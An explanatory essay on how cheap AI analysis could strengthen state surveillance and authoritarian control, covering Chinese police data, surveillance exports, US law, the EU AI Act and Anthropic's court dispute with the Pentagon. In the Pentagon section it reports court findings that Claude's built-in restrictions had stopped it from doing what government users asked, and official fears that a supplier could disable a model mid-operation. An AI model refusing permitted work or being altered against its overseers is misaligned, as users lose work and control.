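Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) interpret these changes using Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of the "narrow corridor", in which a free society depends on a balance between state power and individual liberty. They argue that automating decisions now left to officials' discretion and expanding surveillance could push a country towards a "despotic Leviathan". They also describe the opposite danger, that people and groups outside government gain so much from AI that the state loses its legitimacy.

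Refusals have mattered most when the order was to use force. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel cites the night the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, when border guards refused to shoot people trying to leave. He argues that a government already has a monopoly on violence, and that AI would add "extremely obedient employees" to it. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes a more recent case from 2024, when South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed of himself, and the soldier backed down.

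Barak thinks a loyal AI bureaucracy would be dangerous even without advances in robotics, because the state already has the force it needs. But that force includes people like the guards in Berlin and the soldiers in Seoul, whose refusal made the difference in both cases. A ruler who automates the analysts but still needs human police and soldiers depends on people who could also refuse. Their refusal is a safeguard only if they understand what they are being asked to do, and an officer who receives a name from a computer may know very little about how the system produced it.

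### Evidence from China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the main empirical study, Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest, whether the technology reduces later unrest, and how the contracts affect the companies that win them.

The researchers measured unrest using a database that extracts events from news reports, which gave them 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, they searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from face-recognition companies. One contract, from a city police department in Heilongjiang Province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The researchers then compared 344 prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

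Comparing prefectures with more and less AI would be misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but gives police no obvious reason of its own to buy software. They took 18 weather measures, combined them with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, and let an algorithm select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. To test whether AI suppresses unrest, they estimated

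Unrest = β₁A + β₂W + β₃(W × A) + controls

where W is the unrest that the weather predicts and A is the stock of AI that police had bought by the previous quarter. If β₃ is negative, the same weather leads to less unrest where police have more AI. They estimated β₂ at about 0.92 and β₃ at about −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI (a standard deviation measures how much something typically varies) removed about a quarter of the weather's effect.

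| Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Unrest rises by one standard deviation | Police AI purchases rise by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or 0.35 to 0.38 using the weather method |
| Unrest rises by one standard deviation | Police camera purchases rise by 0.42 to 0.44 standard deviations |
| Police AI stock rises by one standard deviation | Weather that favours unrest has about a quarter less effect |
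| Combined stock of AI and cameras rises by one standard deviation | The same weather has at least half less effect |
| Firm wins its first police contract after local unrest | It produces about 10 more software products over two years |

Several checks support a causal reading. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools did not significantly weaken the link between weather and unrest, so the result doesn't simply reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. Cameras without AI did not suppress unrest either, which fits the claim that the difficulty of interpreting footage had limited surveillance. The results don't show whether surveillance deterred protests or disrupted them, since both would make protests rarer.

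Beraja and colleagues found that AI dampened surges in unrest, but in quarters with average weather the stock of AI made almost no difference. The effect of unrest on purchases is also modest in absolute terms. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, about 18 events in a quarter, corresponds to roughly one more contract, and the average prefecture had only two to three events a quarter. The weather-based estimate of that effect depends partly on how the algorithm randomly splits the data. Across 100 splits, the median was 0.24, well below the headline figure.

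The study gives some support to the idea that AI replaces people. Police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new hires were desk officers rather than patrol officers. The software available then therefore reduced the need for some workers but increased the need for others who could analyse its output. Language models may now do part of that desk work, but the data end too early to show whether they do.

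The contracts also helped the companies. About half of the 10 additional products were for commercial customers, and the economists think access to police data and revenue explains much of the increase. Firms that won these contracts were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contracts came from other agencies in places with similar unrest. This suggests a feedback loop in which unrest leads to contracts that improve the technology, and better technology makes unrest easier to suppress.

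The findings may not generalize far, because the study covers one country and only purchases made before 2020, when police were buying face recognition and not language models. It also counts only unrest that reached the news. The economists argue that Chinese censors generally left local unrest alone, and they found similar numbers in reports from Radio Free Asia. But only about a quarter of the events are protests, and the rest are demands and threats. If the technology made people complain more quietly, they could appear to be complaining less.

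The economists say they don't think China owes its stability primarily to AI. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded dissent in China kept rising as digital control deepened. Both findings could be true, since AI might hold back some unrest while other causes produce more. Nobody seems to have replicated the economists' study with data from the 2020s, so much of the empirical case still rests on it.

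### Exports

Chinese companies also sell surveillance AI to other governments. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on the global trade for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* and found that China exports substantially more than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import the technology, and more likely to get it from China, especially after unrest at home. Police departments within China similarly bought more surveillance AI after unrest.

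Beraja and colleagues found no similar bias toward autocracies in China's exports of other frontier technologies, or in AI that countries import from the United States. This suggests that the pattern isn't just a result of autocracies buying more of everything from China. Imports of Chinese surveillance AI also coincide with a broader decline in the buyers' institutions. That doesn't establish that the AI caused the decline, because a leader who is already weakening the courts may buy it as part of the same effort.

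*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) came closer to measuring the effects of such technology after it arrives. It studied transfers from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and used countries that had followed a similar path to estimate what would have happened in each recipient without them. The effect depended on a country's existing political institutions. Transfers did not systematically increase digital repression in democracies, according to Stanford CDDRL's summary of the research, *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*. Democracies whose elected leaders had weakened their institutions, such as India, seemed more likely to shut down the internet or monitor the media, but were unlikely to use Huawei's technology to block websites or arrest people for their online activity. Telecommunications equipment is not the same as surveillance AI, but this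 is some evidence that the technology strengthens authoritarian practices mainly where political institutions do little to constrain them.

### Democracies

Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, is less confident that democratic institutions will hold. He argues that AI policing causes "authoritarian drift", and that this can happen in a single city or county as well as in a whole country. A police chief or sheriff with automated systems needs fewer officers to control an area, so there are fewer people who might object or report abuses.

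The drift toward authoritarian rule could also happen without officials breaking the law. Almost everyone occasionally speeds or jaywalks. If cameras record every offence, police have grounds to arrest nearly anyone, and under current US law an arrest allows them to search the person and often the car. They could then single out people to arrest for political reasons. To prevent this, Tokson would let police search video after someone has reported a serious crime, but prohibit AI systems from generating their own crime reports.

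Schneier and Penney cite a report that in 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security was rapidly expanding its use of face recognition and social media monitoring to track immigrants, dissidents, journalists and protesters. The department was also monitoring legal observers, who attend demonstrations to record how the police behave. Protesting and observing are lawful, so this is the kind of practice Tokson warned about. The case is weaker evidence that such monitoring deters protest, since residents of Minneapolis still protested peacefully against immigration agents, as Ball describes.

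Sania and colleagues compared six systems, including Flock's plate readers in the United States and police face-recognition vans in Britain, and found features that make AI useful for authoritarian purposes in democracies and autocracies alike. They had expected these features to vary greatly between political systems. The features included gaps in regulation and human oversight that users ignored. It can also be unclear who is responsible for misuse when many agencies and companies share a system. These cases can show how this happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often, since there are only six and they were chosen partly because public documents about them existed.

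In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued that autocracies can only be so repressive because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He wrote that AI would remove that constraint. He also imagined a system that reads billions of conversations and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence agencies on their own citizens, but he fears that AI tools could bypass those safeguards because they need very few people to operate them.

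Amodei was writing about AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, which he thought might be one or two years away. Barak's tax agency does not need AI that advanced, so his version of the argument depends less on forecasts. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject. He recommends denying China advanced chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He also recommends supplying AI to the defence and intelligence agencies of democratic governments, which Anthropic does. But he includes AI companies among the potential threats and calls for close scrutiny of them, which would constrain his own company.

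## The case that cheap surveillance does not guarantee control

### Errors

Amodei's imagined list of everyone who disagrees with the government would contain mistakes. Software that predicts who is a threat needs a decision threshold, just as face recognition does. If the ruler sets it low, the police punish many innocent people, which can provoke a backlash, but a high threshold makes them miss opponents, who can then organize. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" and argue that better engineering won't remove it, because real threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials manipulate the figures.

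The rarity of real threats, or low base rate, does much of the damage. As an illustration, take a country of 100 million people, 10,000 of whom organize protests. Suppose the software detects 99 percent of the organizers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 9,900 organizers and 999,900 innocent people, so about one flag in a hundred is right. The table adds two higher thresholds, and all of its rates are invented:

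| Threshold | Organizers flagged | Organizers missed | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (detects 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 9,900 | 100 | 999,900 | 1% |
| Medium (detects 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| High (detects 60%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 6,000 | 4,000 | 9,999 | 38% |

A government could keep the low threshold and have a language model recheck every flag. At Patel's price, this would cost about $1,000 if the model read 10,000 tokens about each person. If this second model were as accurate as the first and made unrelated errors, 9,801 organizers and 9,999 innocent people would remain on the list. A third such model would remove nearly all the remaining false positives, leaving about 9,700 organizers and 100 innocent people.

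But the models' errors would probably be related, since they would all read the same messages and may have learned from similar data. They might all flag someone who runs a hiking club, for example, because that person also picks dates, sets up chat groups and persuades people to come. If every model made the same mistake about a tenth of the innocent people flagged, about 100,000 of them would stay on the list however often the government rechecked it, and at most one in eleven of the remaining flags would be right. The government would also struggle to measure its error rate, because it would never learn about many of the organizers it missed.

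Anastasopoulos and Lian draw their evidence from China, where the internet regulator has required major platforms since March 2022 to register recommendation algorithms that could affect public opinion or mobilize people. Companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance file details of their systems and must update these filings when the systems change. A major update can trigger a security review. Anastasopoulos and Lian interpret this as a continual struggle over how much error the government can tolerate. The registry suggests that officials care how algorithms are set, but it covers what platforms recommend to users, so it is weak evidence about the thresholds that police use.

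They also describe "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten controls around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosen them after a backlash. Their example is China's zero-covid policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years, until protests broke out across the country in November 2022. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. On 7 December the government announced that it would greatly relax the rules.

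The protests show that even a heavily monitored population can turn out in large numbers, and they may have helped force the government's retreat. The role of the software's errors is less clear. Lockdowns would have angered people even if every classification had been correct, and the economy was also under strain. *AI-tocracy* found evidence that police AI dampened unrest in China in the years before the pandemic, despite any errors it made.

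Some governments accept false positives because the people they wrongly punish have little power to retaliate. In Xinjiang, Chinese authorities combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor Uyghurs. Carrozza and colleagues list this system among the forms of digital control that work as intended.

Indiscriminate punishment weakens deterrence. If police fine half of all marchers $500 but also wrongly fine a fifth of the people who stayed at home the same amount, marching costs on average only $150 more than staying at home. If they fined only marchers, the difference would be $250.

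### Adaptation

People in China adapt to surveillance much as protesters in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia do. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, they wear masks, use coded language and move from public posts to private chats. Carrozza and colleagues point out that a worker with unpaid wages still has a grievance after censors delete the post about it. People can also organize by word of mouth and through offline groups, where software has less to analyse.

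Local officials also adapt. Beijing evaluates them on how well they maintain stability, which gives them a reason to prevent protests and petitions but also to manipulate the statistics. An official who keeps a protest out of the statistics may look as good as one who prevented it. China's leaders may therefore know less about discontent than one would expect from their technology, and a model trained on those statistics would be learning from incomplete data.

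Hiding also has drawbacks for a movement. Organizers need to reach strangers, and the police can usually find whatever strangers can find. A public post might reach 10,000 people in an afternoon. If the news instead spreads privately, with each person telling three trusted friends the next day, it takes about eight days to reach that many people, and any of them could be an informant.

When people organize offline, the government needs human watchers again. China already has them, in a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations that, according to Carrozza and colleagues, long predates the new technology. A government that buys only cameras and software doesn't get this network. Carrozza and colleagues still expect AI to help aspiring autocracies most, because these governments can now buy parts of a system that China took decades to build.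 Such a government could gain a great deal and still have much less control than China has.

Surveillance also works partly because people overestimate it, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call the "panopticon bluff". Anastasopoulos says in *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, the University of Georgia's summary of the research, that people's fear diminishes once they recognize the limits of surveillance. He and Lian advise democracy activists to explain what the systems can't do. This advice is good only while the limits are real, and some have been shrinking. For example, an AI agent can now identify, for a few dollars, some people who post under a pseudonym.

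### The law on purchased data

Bankston and Soltani wanted the law to replace the protection that high costs once gave, but US constitutional law often does not do so. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they share with a company. The doctrine has exceptions, such as *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for a week or more of a person's phone location records. Patel was therefore somewhat too broad when he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the doctrine applies to data held by banks, phone carriers, internet providers and email services.

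Agencies can often avoid the need for a warrant by buying data. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, explained how on the podcast EconTalk (2026). A weather app needs a phone's location, and its developer may sell the location records. An agency can buy them and combine them with web-browsing data and satellite images to learn a lot about one person. Ball said that in many areas of national security law, this doesn't count as surveillance if the data is commercially available.

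Agencies used to reserve such work for important targets because it took so much of their analysts' time. AI relaxes that constraint without any change in the law. In a March 2026 court filing, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (ACLU and CDT 2026) also warned of the dangers of applying AI to the data that the US military and other agencies collect.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

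The filing supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Department of War (the Pentagon). The dispute is partly about this gap in the law. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company believed AI made surveillance possible in ways that existing law "was not written to address".

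On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

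The government argued that military decisions belong to the president and the Pentagon, and that no supplier should have a veto over them. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026), a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

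Patel, who sided with Anthropic, found some of this reasonable. He said that as defence secretary he would probably have turned down a contract with such terms. But he objected to the government's attempt to punish Anthropic when it could have gone to a competitor.

He was less impressed by the assurance that mass surveillance is illegal. After 2001, the NSA relied on a law that let it collect records "relevant" to an investigation. It reasoned that every phone record in the country was relevant because some might prove useful later, and ran the programme for years with secret court approval. A contract that permits all lawful uses could therefore permit whatever the government's lawyers can justify.

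Anthropic sued in two courts under two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The Pentagon had based its case on a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it had no access to the model after delivery. MeriTalk reported that Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

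A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling 2–1 for the government under the other statute. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. The judges noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to Lin's order, such refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one made for national security work.

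The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

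The courts were deciding whether the government could exclude Anthropic, not whether it may use AI to analyse Americans' data in bulk. Either way, the Pentagon can buy AI from someone else. Anthropic's restrictions also depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the terms technically, according to Lin's order. OpenAI reached an agreement in principle with the Pentagon that, according to Dean Ball, lacks the same contractual protections and relies on technical safeguards. The idea is that the model itself could detect and refuse requests for domestic mass surveillance.

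Patel thinks a company's refusal to help with mass surveillance will be easy to bypass. He expects open models, which the government could run itself, to be good enough by 2028 even if every leading company refuses. Even so, he praised Anthropic's refusal for helping to set a norm. He argued that once the technology exists, the only remaining barrier will be the political expectation that "this is not something we do here".

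Refusal by police or soldiers is harder to bypass. Autocrats still depend on enforcers who "can shirk, defect, or disobey", according to the summary of Jie (Jason) Lian's article "Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem" (*Journal of Democracy*, October 2026).

### Limits in the European Union

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has restricted police use of real-time remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places. Police may use it only to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing these uses, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each one. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV.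 The United States has no comparable federal law.

The European ban has large gaps. Looser rules apply to searches of recorded footage. Those rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, which covers much of what intelligence agencies do.

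The AI Act may be difficult to enforce when a national government tests its limits. In March 2025, Hungary changed its law to ban Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify attendees. Tens of thousands of people still marched in Budapest that June. The AI Act may prevent some of the spying that Schneier expects from democratic governments, but a similar law would do little in a country whose courts can't overrule its leader.

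### Public safety

Voters may want some of this surveillance because it can prevent serious crimes. David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined secret evidence for his *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) and found a proven operational case for bulk interception of communications, bulk collection of communications records and the use of large personal datasets. These powers had helped in counter-terrorism, cyber-defence and investigations of child sexual abuse. His conclusion did not cover whether the safeguards against abuse were adequate. The NSA's far weaker results from phone records suggest that usefulness varies greatly between programmes.

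Police can also avoid much of the base-rate problem when they look for known people. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025, its live face-recognition cameras scanned about 3 million faces, led to 962 arrests and produced 10 false alerts. An officer can check an alert on the spot by asking the person for identification. Police have no equivalent way to check a prediction that someone will organize a protest.

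In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. He warns that one might be black, meaning that it would by default destroy the civilization that invented it. One of his examples is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials. Among billions of people, a few would probably use one. Punishing them afterwards would be too late, so prevention might require constant surveillance of everyone.

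Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a device with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He calculated that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of its economic output. Patel's estimate of $315 a year per camera would fall to about $32 at the lowest token price, so Bostrom's figure is plausible for the screening, though the devices and officers would add to the cost.

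Bostrom weighs this against other considerations, and acknowledges that the same system could help a despot stay in power. Even a 1 percent chance each year that an abusive government takes control of the system would add up to about a 40 percent chance over 50 years. Carrozza and colleagues note that once a government connects a face-recognition network to its national ID database, the network is hard to remove, whoever holds power.

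Searching for bomb-makers would also produce far more false positives than searching for protest organizers. With 10 bomb-makers among 100 million people, an error rate of 1 percent would produce about 100,000 false flags for each real one. If the threat were as serious as the one Bostrom describes, investigating everyone flagged could still be worthwhile, but punishing people for being flagged would be indefensible.

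### Watching the state

Citizens can also use AI to watch the government. A journalist could have a model search thousands of contracts for signs of corruption, and residents could analyse their own videos of the police. Patel hoped that AI would help citizens in this way but doubted that it would help them as much as it helps the government. He argued that AI gives everyone more leverage on the assets and authority they already have, and that the government starts with a monopoly on violence.

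Access to data is unequal too, because a government can buy or demand people's records while keeping its own secret. A journalist who finds evidence of abuse still needs a court, a legislature or the voters to act on it. Citizens therefore have the best chance of using AI to hold their government to account in countries that already have disclosure laws and independent courts. Even Anthropic, a large company with a direct interest, did not see the documents behind its designation until it sued the government.
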